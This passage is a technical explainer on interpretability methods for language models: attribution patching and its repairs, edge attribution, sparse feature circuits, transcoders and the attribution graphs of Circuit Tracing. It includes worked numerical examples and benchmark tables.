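The estimate for m is exact because nothing nonlinear comes after m. For the same reason, Kramár and colleagues score neurons by their outputs, not their inputs. The estimates also depend on which prompt is the base. If the other prompt is the base, the neuron is off and the slope for a1 is only 1. The estimated effect of patching a1 from 1 to 2 is then +1, although y actually rises by 5.

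The two directions of patching also test different things. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the right answer, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the right answer depends on the clean one. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, patching in clean activations one head at a time identifies both heads, but patching in corrupted ones identifies neither because the other head still produces the right answer.

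Nanda compared the estimates with real patches on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. The two agreed well for the outputs of attention heads and of most layers, but poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. One would expect this from a linear approximation, since replacing the whole stream at a position is a large change. Normalisation adds to the error because the model divides the stream by its overall size before each layer, and the gradient approximates this division poorly when the patch changes the stream's direction a lot. As a remedy, Nanda suggested treating the divisor as a constant in the backward pass.

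Nanda recommended using the method to generate hypotheses, then checking the top-ranked components with real patches. Underestimates are a bigger problem than overestimates under this procedure, because the check exposes overestimates but nobody will check an important component that scores near zero.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for components of this kind and found two common causes. One is attention weights that are already close to 0 or 1. An attention head compares a *query* vector from the current position with a *key* vector from each available position. Each comparison gives a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into weights that add up to 1 and set how much the head draws from each position.

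When an attention head has only two positions to attend to, its weight on one of them is the sigmoid of that position's logit advantage. At an advantage of 5, the weight is w = 0.993 and the slope is w(1 − w) = 0.0066. Suppose a patched key shifts the advantage by −10, to −5. The linear estimate of the change in weight is −10 × 0.0066, or about −0.07. The true weight falls to 0.007, a change of −0.99, so the head has moved almost all its attention to the other position. Attribution patching underestimates this change by a factor of about 15.

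The fix is to compute this step exactly. For each query or key, the method recalculates the attention weights with the patched value, then multiplies the change in the weights by the slope of the metric with respect to them. In the example, it uses a change of −0.99 instead of −0.07. It still approximates the rest of the network with a straight line. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

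The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the metric by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer that reacts to it, for a total effect of 1. If the backward pass overestimates the later layer's reaction by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

To deal with this, Kramár and colleagues run one backward pass for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. They then average the absolute values of the scores, dividing by one less than the number of layers because blocking a component's own layer makes its score zero. In a 24-layer model, the component above would score 10 when the reacting layer is blocked, 0 when its own layer is blocked, and 0.1 in the other 22 passes. The average is 12.2/23 = 0.53, which is still too low but much harder to overlook. They call this technique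 GradDrop, and they call the combination of the two repairs AtP*.

Some evidence suggests cancellation. In Pythia-12B, two of the three neurons that GradDrop recovered most clearly had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 among components with any direct effect. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes.

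Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights. They patched components in order of estimated score and counted the forward passes needed to find those with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching clearly beat patching components in no particular order, patching fixed blocks of components and then searching inside the best blocks, and patching many random subsets. The repairs improved it further. Attribution patching did only somewhat worse on two unrelated passages of text than on carefully matched prompts, which is some evidence that it does not depend on careful matching.

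GradDrop was less useful when scores were averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to be specific to one pair. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend full AtP* for a single pair of prompts. For averages over many pairs, they recommend the softmax repair alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

The paper also provides a statistical check for missed components. It patches random subsets of the components outside the top 1,024, then uses a significance test to put an upper bound on the effect any one of them could have. The tests measure only the ranking, not how close the scores are to the true effects.

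### How large the errors are

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measures the errors in these linear estimates. If a patch moves an activation by δ, the estimate leaves out the second-order Taylor term, ½ δᵀHδ, plus smaller terms. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation, and it depends on everything between the activation and the output. In the paper's measurements on neurons, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04).

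They conclude that local repairs, including the one in AtP*, leave most of the error uncorrected. This may be true, but they did not run AtP*. Its softmax repair recomputes a step exactly rather than relying on local curvature, so the result for neurons is weak evidence of how well that repair handles saturated attention.

Their own correction adds the second-order term, either in one step or in several smaller steps along the patch. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

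| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2 9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

Attribution patching's scores for the most important components are off by 20% to 60%, which is too much to treat them as effect sizes. The rankings are more reliable. On the IOI task in GPT-2, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads that real patching ranks highest. It ranked the remaining head 27th instead of 7th because it underestimated that head's effect by a factor of 4.4.

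Integrated gradients, taken along the path of the patch, should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows, because of the completeness property. On factual recall in Gemma-2 2B, however, ten steps left an error of 40.6%, and the five-step correction left 40.7%. Since two different methods left nearly the same error, part of the measured error likely comes from something other than curvature.

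The correction also has limited practical use. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head, while patching a head directly takes one forward pass and has no approximation error. They suggest correcting only the heads that a reliability score flags, but their score contains the same second-order term, so computing it for every head already takes most of the computation. The analysis seems more useful for explaining where the errors come from.

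### From components to connections

A ranking of components does not show how they are connected. Researchers describe a mechanism as a *circuit*, a subset of a model's components together with the edges between them. An edge from u to v is the part of v's input that comes from u. To patch an edge, we change u's output in v's input but not in the input of any other component. A model has many more edges than components. GPT-2 Small has 156 components, counting attention heads and MLP layers, and about 11,300 pairs in which one comes before the other. ACDC, an automated method from 2023, patched edges one at a time and often took hours to find a circuit.

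Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the linear estimate to edges and pruned those with the lowest scores. The extension needs no further backward passes, because the input of v is the residual stream, which is a sum of everything written before it. Changing u's output by some vector changes v's input by the same vector, so the score is

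```
edge score (u → v) = (u_other − u_base) · ∂metric/∂(input of v)
```

The backward pass computes the slope for each v once, and the same slope is used for every edge into v. Using two forward passes and one backward pass, Syed and colleagues recovered known circuits better than all earlier methods did, on average across their tasks.

*Edge attribution patching*, or EAP, has the weaknesses of the linear estimate. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, note that it can overestimate edges and that it fails when the gradient of the metric is zero. The gradient is zero for any smooth metric that measures the distance between the patched model's output and its original output, because that distance is at its minimum before patching. Every edge then scores zero.

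Hanna and colleagues addressed both problems in 2024 by combining EAP with integrated gradients. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as taking several steps from one prompt's input embeddings to the other's and averaging the slopes. It typically takes five steps, so it needs about five times as much computation as EAP. In the softmax example, the average slope at logits of 5, 3, 1, −1 and −3 is 0.098, so the predicted change in the attention weight is −0.98, compared with a true change of −0.99.

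Another version takes the steps in each layer's activations instead of in the input. It has to handle the layers one at a time, because changing the activations of an early layer changes those of later layers, so the computation also grows with the depth of the model.

### Sparse feature circuits

A circuit made of attention heads and MLP layers is hard to interpret, because each of these usually does several unrelated things. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used smaller units. They trained *sparse autoencoders*, models that rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few active features:

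```
x = f_1·v_1 + f_2·v_2 + … + b + error
```

Each v_i is the fixed direction of feature i, f_i is that feature's activation on the current input, b is a constant vector, and most f_i are zero. Marks and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each attention output, MLP output and residual stream vector in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as x has entries, and its reconstruction left out 1% to 15% of the variance in x. They kept the leftover error as an extra node in the circuit, so the features and errors together still reproduce the model exactly.

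The features are then ordinary quantities in the computation, so attribution patching can score them like any others. When a prompt has no counterpart, the replacement value is zero. Marks and colleagues found that the linear estimate was accurate for most features but too low in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. They therefore used integrated gradients with ten steps for the main experiments, which was practical because the model was so small.

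For the edges they used the same kind of linear approximation. By the chain rule, the estimated effect of u on the metric through its edge to a later feature d is a product of three factors:

```
edge score (u → d) = ∂metric/∂d × ∂d/∂u × (u_other − u_base)
```

In the toy network, setting a1 from 2 to 0 has an estimated effect of 2 × 3 × (−2) = −12 through m and 1 × (−2) = −2 directly. These two edge scores add up to −14, a1's node score.

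The middle factor, ∂d/∂u, is an entry of a Jacobian between features. Edges require more computation than nodes because one backward pass from the metric is enough for all the nodes, but the Jacobian takes another pass for each target feature. EAP avoids these extra passes because its sources add their outputs directly to the input of its targets, but the path between two sparse features can run through an attention or MLP layer. Marks and colleagues limit the number of targets by discarding low-scoring features before computing any edges. They also use stop-gradients and efficient ways of multiplying by Jacobians.

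They tested the circuits by ablation on subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose between, for example, "is" and "are". They set every node outside the circuit to its average value and measured the *faithfulness*:

```
faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))
```

Here m(M) is the metric for the full model, m(C) for the model with only the circuit intact, and m(∅) for the model with everything ablated. Fewer than 100 nodes in the feature circuit explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. Ablating a few features from the circuit destroyed the performance, while doing the same with neurons required ablating hundreds.

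However, the circuits relied partly on error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Faithfulness was also measured only from layer 2 onwards, because features in the earliest layers mostly respond to specific tokens.

A practical test gave stronger evidence that the rankings were useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female. They inspected the 67 features in its circuit and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. Ablating these 55 raised the classifier's accuracy on balanced data from 61.9% to 88.5% and lowered its agreement with gender from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

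The comparison with neurons has not held up as well. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B. They point out that the earlier "neurons" were entries of the MLP layer's output, which its second matrix computes by mixing the actual neurons together. When they used the activations before that matrix, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. Sparse features kept a small advantage with integrated gradients, but not with a newer attribution method. With the newer method, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness.

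### Results on a shared benchmark

By 2025 there were many such methods, and each had mostly been tested on its authors' own tasks. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare them. It has four tasks: IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Each prompt has a fixed counterpart, and everything outside the circuit takes its values from the model's run on that counterpart.

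The benchmark measures the faithfulness of a method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plots the results as a curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve. A higher CPR is better and indicates that the method finds components that help with the task. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. A lower CMD is better and indicates that the circuits match the full model, including components that work against the right answer. CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit without those components may give the right answer a larger advantage than the full model does.

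The table gives CMD for three model-task combinations, along with averages over all 11. The CPR averages use scores for the same methods from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

| Method | CMD: IOI, Qwen | CMD: IOI, Llama | CMD: ARC Challenge, Llama | Mean CMD | Mean CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 | – |
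| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| EAP | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| EAP, integrated over inputs | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 1.56 |
| EAP, integrated over activations | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 1.30 |

Mueller and colleagues rate the version integrated over inputs as the best on average. On CMD, its lead over plain EAP is tiny and comes entirely from the IOI task on Qwen. On CPR, it beats plain EAP on all 11 combinations of task and model, often by a wide margin. The additional passes therefore help find components that support the right answer, but make little difference for reproducing the model's overall behaviour. Node scores do badly partly because the benchmark counts all of a node's outgoing edges towards the circuit's size whenever the node is included.

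Actually patching every edge did not reliably beat the approximations. It was practical only on the smaller models, where its CMD was 0.02 for GPT-2 on IOI but 0.49 for Qwen on the same task. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow. They also note a more basic limit of both patching and gradient scores, which is that each score measures the effect of changing one edge alone, while a circuit test changes thousands together. A method could therefore estimate individual patches perfectly and still choose a poor circuit.

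Another track of the benchmark compares ways of finding a concept in an activation vector. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the vector's raw entries, which agrees with the later results on neurons.

Arad and colleagues report on a 2025 competition on the benchmark, in which three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. The most successful entries kept the gradient scores but changed how they were processed. One team resampled the training data and dropped edges whose scores changed sign between samples. It also balanced edges with positive scores against edges with large scores of either sign. This gave a higher CPR than EAP integrated over inputs in 7 of the 9 combinations the team entered. CMD was about the same except on multiple-choice questions with Llama, where it was much worse (0.45 against 0.14). Another team averaged the scores of the three EAP variants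 and a method that learns which edges to prune. On the IOI task with GPT-2, this raised CPR from 1.85 to 2.43, slightly above the 2.30 from patching every edge.

Some competing methods do not use gradients. Hsu and colleagues split each activation into a part due to a chosen component and a remainder, and carry both forward through the network. On three tasks whose circuits researchers had worked out by hand, their method identified the right attention heads with an average AUC of 97%. It did slightly better than EAP on two of the tasks and was about as fast. In 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that the best attribution method on MIB was RelP, which takes a single backward pass but changes the rules for nonlinear steps.

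## Direct influence between sparse features, 2024 to 2025

Marks and colleagues scored the edges of their circuits with the derivative of one sparse feature with respect to another. An ordinary backward pass is unsuitable here because it returns total influence. In the toy network, the total influence of a1 on y is 7. A graph that used this value for the edge from a1 to y, and also had edges from a1 to m and from m to y, would count the route through m twice. Marks and colleagues avoided this double counting with stop-gradients. In the toy network, a stop-gradient on m would leave only the direct influence of 1.

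A stop-gradient on m makes sense only if m is itself a node in the graph. If m is an ordinary neuron in an MLP layer between two features, the direct influence of a1 on y includes the path through m, so it is 7 when m is on and 1 when m is off. A real MLP layer has thousands of neurons, and different prompts switch on different ones, so the derivative between two features on either side of the layer applies only to the prompt it was computed on.

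*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames, before an MLP layer, that on one prompt strongly activates a feature after the layer. We can't tell from the derivative on that prompt whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames would still activate it in another context.

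### Transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues dealt with this by replacing the MLP layer. A *transcoder* is a wide, sparse substitute for the layer, trained to produce the same output from the same input:

```
z     = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)
TC(x) = W_dec·z + b_dec
loss  = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)
```

Here x is the input to the MLP layer, z lists the activations of the transcoder's features, and b_enc and b_dec are constant vectors. Row i of the matrix W_enc is the *encoder vector* of feature i, the direction in which it reads the stream. Column i of W_dec is its *decoder vector*, the direction in which it writes. λ sets how strongly training favours few active features. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but its output has to match the MLP layer's output instead of its own input, so each feature reads from the layer's input and writes to its output.

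To find the influence of a feature s on a feature t in a later layer, we start with t's pre-activation. This is the dot product of t's encoder vector, enc_t, with the residual stream, plus a constant. The stream is a sum of everything that earlier layers have written, and one term in the sum is s's activation z_s times its decoder vector dec_s. The direct contribution of s to t at the same position is therefore

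```
z_s × (dec_s · enc_t)
```

The activation z_s depends on the prompt, but the dot product contains only weights, so it is the same for every prompt. No MLP neurons appear in the formula. If we treat m in the toy network as a transcoder feature with encoder vector (3, −4), a unit of a1 adds 3 to m's pre-activation and a unit of a2 subtracts 4, whatever the prompt.

The ReLU is still there, but it is now inside the features, at the end of each edge. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) developed the same idea independently in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They accept this nonlinearity but not the MLP's own because sparse features are interpretable, so a researcher can treat each one as a step in the computation. An MLP's neurons usually aren't, so listing them as steps explains little. This argument is about interpretability rather than mathematics,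 since the pre-activation of an ordinary neuron is also linear in the stream and the same formula works with neurons as the features. The later finding by Arora and colleagues that circuits of neurons can be about as small as circuits of sparse features therefore weakens the case for transcoders, but not the case for computing edges this way.

An attention head's output at one position is a sum over earlier positions. Each term is the stream at an earlier position multiplied by an attention weight and a fixed matrix, the head's *OV matrix*, which determines what the head copies. Dunefsky and colleagues make the further assumption that the attention weights are constant, which makes the output linear in the stream. They also replace the normalisation before each layer with multiplication by a constant, which they estimate from the sizes of the vectors before and after normalisation.

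They then trace a feature's causes backwards by finding the sources that contribute most to it, then the sources of those, keeping only the strongest paths at each step. They point out that this calculation is equivalent to gradient times input.

As a test, they tried to work out what features in GPT-2 Small respond to without looking at any text. One feature in the ninth layer received strong contributions from a semicolon at the current position, and from features for years, surnames and an opening bracket at earlier positions. They guessed that it responds to semicolons in academic citations. They then looked at the examples that activated it most, which included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This is good evidence that the edges carry real information, though it comes from a handful of case studies.

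Transcoder features did not seem worse than sparse autoencoder features. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder. For a given number of active features, substituting a transcoder harmed the language model's predictions no more than substituting a sparse autoencoder did. This comparison may favour transcoders slightly, because the learning rate was the one that worked best for transcoders.

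Ge and colleagues combined transcoders for the MLP layers of GPT-2 Small with sparse autoencoders for the attention outputs and embeddings. With the attention weights fixed, every edge in their graph is linear, but indirect effects can be nonlinear because the features along the path can switch off. They traced a feature that is active inside square brackets. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", an opening-bracket feature contributed 104% of the traced feature's activation at "1" and 314% at "3". A contribution can exceed 100% because others are negative. At "3", the text has already closed one bracket, and a closing-bracket feature cancels much of the contribution from the opening brackets.

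### Training for sparse derivatives

A transcoder makes the derivatives between features simple by changing what lies between them. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the MLP layer and look for features between which most derivatives are close to zero. They train one sparse autoencoder on the layer's input and another on its output. The function between the two sets of features decodes the input features into an ordinary vector, runs the MLP layer on it, and encodes the result into output features. The training loss is

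```
loss = input error + output error + (λ/k²) × Σ |∂(output feature i)/∂(input feature j)|
```

The sum runs over all pairs i and j. Each autoencoder keeps k features active for a token, with k = 32 in the main experiments. Without the last term, this would train two ordinary sparse autoencoders.

With 32,000 features on each side, the Jacobian has about a billion entries per token, or a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens. Farnik and colleagues computed derivatives only between active features, 32 on each side, which leaves 1,024 entries per token. They also derived a formula for these entries that takes three matrix multiplications and no backward passes. On a small model, training a pair of autoencoders with the Jacobian term took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary autoencoder, so the term added about 10% to the time for training two.

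The penalty made the Jacobians much sparser, with little loss in reconstruction quality and similar interpretability scores. The effect was larger in trained language models than in copies with random weights, which suggests that the sparse connections partly reflect something the models learned. However, two autoencoders that are flexible enough might produce some of the sparsity by themselves.

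Farnik and colleagues also tested whether the derivatives predict larger changes. They lowered an input feature's activation by 1 (the median activation was 2.5) and measured the change in an output feature. For 97.7% of 10 million pairs, the derivative predicted the size of the change almost exactly. Since training pushes most derivatives towards zero, many of these pairs presumably agree because the predicted and measured changes are both tiny. The result also concerns a single MLP layer, so it's compatible with the large errors Zhang and Wang found over whole networks.

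A transcoder feature identifies a piece of computation inside the layer, while a Jacobian sparse autoencoder identifies the few input features that affect a given output feature. Farnik and colleagues argue that this difference rules out any meaningful quantitative comparison for now. Transcoders have two practical advantages for tracing a prompt through a whole model. Their weights give connections that hold across prompts, whereas the derivative through a real MLP layer depends on which neurons are active. The Jacobian method has also been limited to one MLP layer at a time.

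### Cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the transcoder approach to complete graphs of how a model arrives at a token. They worked at Anthropic with an 18-layer research model and with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. Their *cross-layer transcoder* differs from an ordinary one in that a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

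```
a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ · x^ℓ)
ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ)·a^1 + W_dec^(2→ℓ)·a^2 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ)·a^ℓ
```

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ contains the activations of the features that read from it, and ŷ^ℓ is the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output. W_dec^(k→ℓ) contains the vectors that features from layer k use to write to layer ℓ. JumpReLU keeps numbers above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction errors over all layers, plus a penalty on active features.

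The extra decoders are meant to shorten the graphs. Models often amplify the same information over several layers, and separate transcoders represent this as a chain of nearly identical features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder replaced with features in the first layer. In one comparison on an analogy about capitals, the average path length fell from 3.7 to 2.3. But the shorter graph can omit part of the mechanism. In the longer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers. If the model really works this way, the cross-layer graph omits that interaction.

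The simplest way to use the transcoder is to run the model with every MLP output replaced by the transcoder's reconstruction. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, which had 10 million features, the resulting model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with high confidence. This is impressive for a complete substitute, but not enough to explain a particular prediction. Small errors in one layer change the input to the next and grow as they pass through the model.

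### The local replacement model

To remove this mismatch, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. They run the original model once and store its attention weights, MLP outputs, and normalisation divisors. In the replacement model, transcoder features replace the MLP neurons, and an error vector at every layer and position makes up the difference between the reconstruction and the real MLP output. The attention weights and divisors stay fixed at their stored values. On this prompt, all the replacement model's MLP outputs and logits then match the original's exactly.

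The match is not evidence that the transcoder is good, because the error vectors guarantee it. With a bad transcoder, they would carry most of the information. Ameisen and colleagues therefore show them in the graph as error nodes, like those of Marks and colleagues. An error node sends edges to later features but receives none, since the method doesn't explain where the error comes from. In the graph for a scrambled-letter request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes. This made it impossible to trace the features behind the model's refusal to their source.

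In the toy network, the neuron contributes 2 × 2 = 4 to y. If a transcoder reconstructed only 3.6 of this, an error node would contribute the other 0.4, and y would still be 5.

In an *attribution graph*, each edge is the direct influence of one node on another. The nodes include the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features and the most likely output tokens. About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so researchers look at a pruned version of the graph.

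### Deriving the edge weight

Ameisen and colleagues compute these edges with what they call backwards Jacobians. Consider a source feature s with activation a_s, at layer ℓ_s and token position c_s, and a target feature t at layer ℓ_t and position c_t. We want the part of t's pre-activation that comes directly from s.

At each layer ℓ from ℓ_s to ℓ_t − 1, the source adds the vector a_s·dec_s^ℓ to the residual stream at its own position. Here dec_s^ℓ is the decoder vector with which it writes to layer ℓ. We then need to know what this addition becomes by the time it reaches t. In the original model this would be complicated, because the addition could change three things on the way:

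- It could change the outputs of later MLP layers. A stop-gradient on these outputs blocks this route, because the graph already represents it as separate edges into and out of the features in those layers.
- It could change where attention heads attend. A stop-gradient on the attention weights leaves only the change in what the heads copy, which is linear.
- It could change the size of the stream, and so the divisor in each normalisation step. With a stop-gradient on the divisor, normalisation only multiplies by a fixed number.

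What remains is a fixed linear map from the stream at the source to the stream at the target. Its matrix is the *frozen Jacobian*, J▼(c_s, ℓ → c_t, ℓ_t), where the triangle indicates the stop-gradients. Multiplying the source's addition by this matrix gives what arrives at the target. The target reads the result by taking the dot product with its encoder vector, enc_t. Adding up the layers to which s writes gives

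```
w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ  enc_tᵀ · J▼(c_s, ℓ → c_t, ℓ_t) · dec_s^ℓ
A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)
```

The number w is the derivative of t's pre-activation with respect to s's activation, with the stop-gradients in place. A is the *edge weight*. It is a form of gradient times activation, except that the gradient covers only direct routes. (Ameisen and colleagues write the three factors in the reverse order and transpose the matrix, which gives the same number.)

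The formula has the form of a vector-Jacobian product, so one backward pass is enough to compute all the edges into a target t. A program places enc_t at the target's position and runs the pass with the stop-gradients on, which computes enc_tᵀ·J▼ for every earlier layer and position. The edge from each source is the dot product of this result with the source's decoder vectors, times the source's activation. A full graph needs one backward pass for each target.

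The formula changes only slightly for the other edges. If the source is a token, its embedding replaces a_s·dec_s, and if the source is an error node, the error vector replaces a_s·dec_s. If the target is an output token, the direction that determines its logit replaces enc_t.

### Paths through the frozen Jacobian

With MLP outputs held constant, information can move only along the residual stream or through attention heads. The frozen Jacobian is therefore a sum over all paths made of these two kinds of steps. A residual step leaves the vector and its position unchanged. An attention step multiplies the vector by the head's attention weight and OV matrix, and can move it to a later position. The matrix for a path is the product of the matrices for its steps.

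Suppose two attention layers with one head each lie between the source and the target, and both features are at the same position. Let α1 and α2 be the weights with which the heads attend from this position to itself, and let OV1 and OV2 be their matrices. Leaving out the normalisation factors, there are four paths:

```
J▼ = I + α1·OV1 + α2·OV2 + α2·α1·OV2·OV1
```

No path can leave the position and come back, because attention in these models only moves information forwards. If we shrink the stream to a single number, we can work out the whole sum by hand. With α1 = 0.5, OV1 = 3, α2 = 0.2 and OV2 = −2, it looks like this:

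| Path | Product of steps | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream only | 1 | 1 |
| Head in the first layer | 0.5 × 3 | 1.5 |
| Head in the second layer | 0.2 × (−2) | −0.4 |
| Both heads | 1.5 × (−0.4) | −0.6 |
| Sum | | 1.5 |

If the source is at an earlier position than the target, every path has to include at least one attention step, since the residual stream doesn't carry information between positions. As before, the backward pass adds up the paths without listing them.

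The path that uses only the residual stream contributes enc_t · dec_s for each layer the source writes to. This is the constant weight that Dunefsky and colleagues hoped would describe a model's general behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of these weights are misleading when there are millions of features, a problem they call *interference*. All the features share one stream, so almost any two have some connection, even if they never occur together. In a sample from the 18-layer model, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never both active in about 150 million tokens.

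Multiplying each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together made the connections much easier to interpret. However, this ranks some tiny weights highly, and it handles inhibition badly, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active at the same time. Constant weights therefore work best within a narrow domain, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for adding two-digit numbers. For most other purposes, we need to use the prompt to determine which connections are in use.

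### What adds up exactly

The toy network's features are a1, a2 and m, and the target is either m or y. The network has no attention or normalisation to freeze, so the only stop-gradient is the one on m when y is the target.

| Edge | Source activation | Frozen derivative w | Edge weight A |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 → m | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| a2 → m | 1 | −4 | −4 |
| a1 → y | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| m → y | 2 | 2 | 4 |
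| a2 → y | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The weights of the edges into m add up to 2, which is its pre-activation h, and the weights of the edges into y add up to 5, which is y. The same holds in a real attribution graph, apart from constant terms. The formula printed in *Circuit Tracing* sets the pre-activation equal to the sum of the derivatives w, which must be a slip, because the derivatives for m add up to 3 − 4 = −1 rather than 2.

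Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, who apply the method to models that generate images, give the full identity:

```
h_t − b_t = sum of A(s→t) over all sources s
```

Here h_t is the target's pre-activation, and b_t collects the terms that don't depend on the sources, such as the transcoders' constant vectors. The sum includes the edges from error nodes and embeddings, and is exact only for the unpruned graph. The identity applies to the pre-activation, not the activation, because the ReLU comes after the sum. It can therefore also be used to explain why a feature is inactive, by showing which sources keep its pre-activation below zero.

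So the edges divide up the value that a feature has on this prompt, but they do not in general give its response to a large change. In the toy network, setting a1 to zero lowers m's pre-activation by exactly 6, from 2 to −4, but m itself falls by only 2 because it can't go below zero. Following the edges on to y therefore gives a fall in y of 14 instead of 6, the same overestimate as gradient times activation.

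The toy example makes the method look better than it is, because nothing in the example is an approximation. In a language model, changing a source also changes the attention weights and the divisors that the frozen Jacobian holds constant. The MLP layers may also respond differently from the transcoder that replaces them, and the error vectors would no longer be correct. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. They therefore treat a graph as a set of hypotheses to test on the original model.

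### From a graph to an intervention

One of their case studies uses the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which names a made-up organisation. The 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The tokenizer marks capital letters separately, so the three letters form a single token, and the graph can start from one logit.

Many features in the graph do nearly the same thing. For example, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts, and all three have positive edges to the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues grouped such features by hand into *supernodes*. This makes the graph readable, but the grouping depends on their judgement.

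The grouped graph has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". The features for each word promote features for saying its first letter in the right place in the acronym. For example, "Digital" leads to "say D_" and "Analytics" leads to "say _A". These feed into features such as "say DA_" and "say DAG", which raise the logit for "DAG". The word features also have direct edges to the logit, which pass only through attention heads. Other features represent being inside an acronym and having already written its N. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because it mainly affects where the model attends, and freezing the attention weights leaves such effects out.

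To test the paths, they reversed one supernode at a time in the original model, multiplying each of its features' activations by −1. Because a feature writes to several layers, they had to choose a range of layers for the change. Within this range, they fixed the MLP outputs at their original values plus the change, and they let the model run normally after it. They kept the attention weights fixed throughout.

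Reversing the features for a word suppressed the features for its initial letter. Reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also suppressed "say DA_", as expected from the graph. The first finding is less informative because, when attention is frozen, a change to one feature is almost certain to have the predicted effect on the features it influences directly. The experiment uses the same decoder and encoder vectors as the edge, and Ameisen and colleagues say that they get these direct effects "for free". The effects also mostly continued through intermediate features to later ones and to the output, which is a stronger test.

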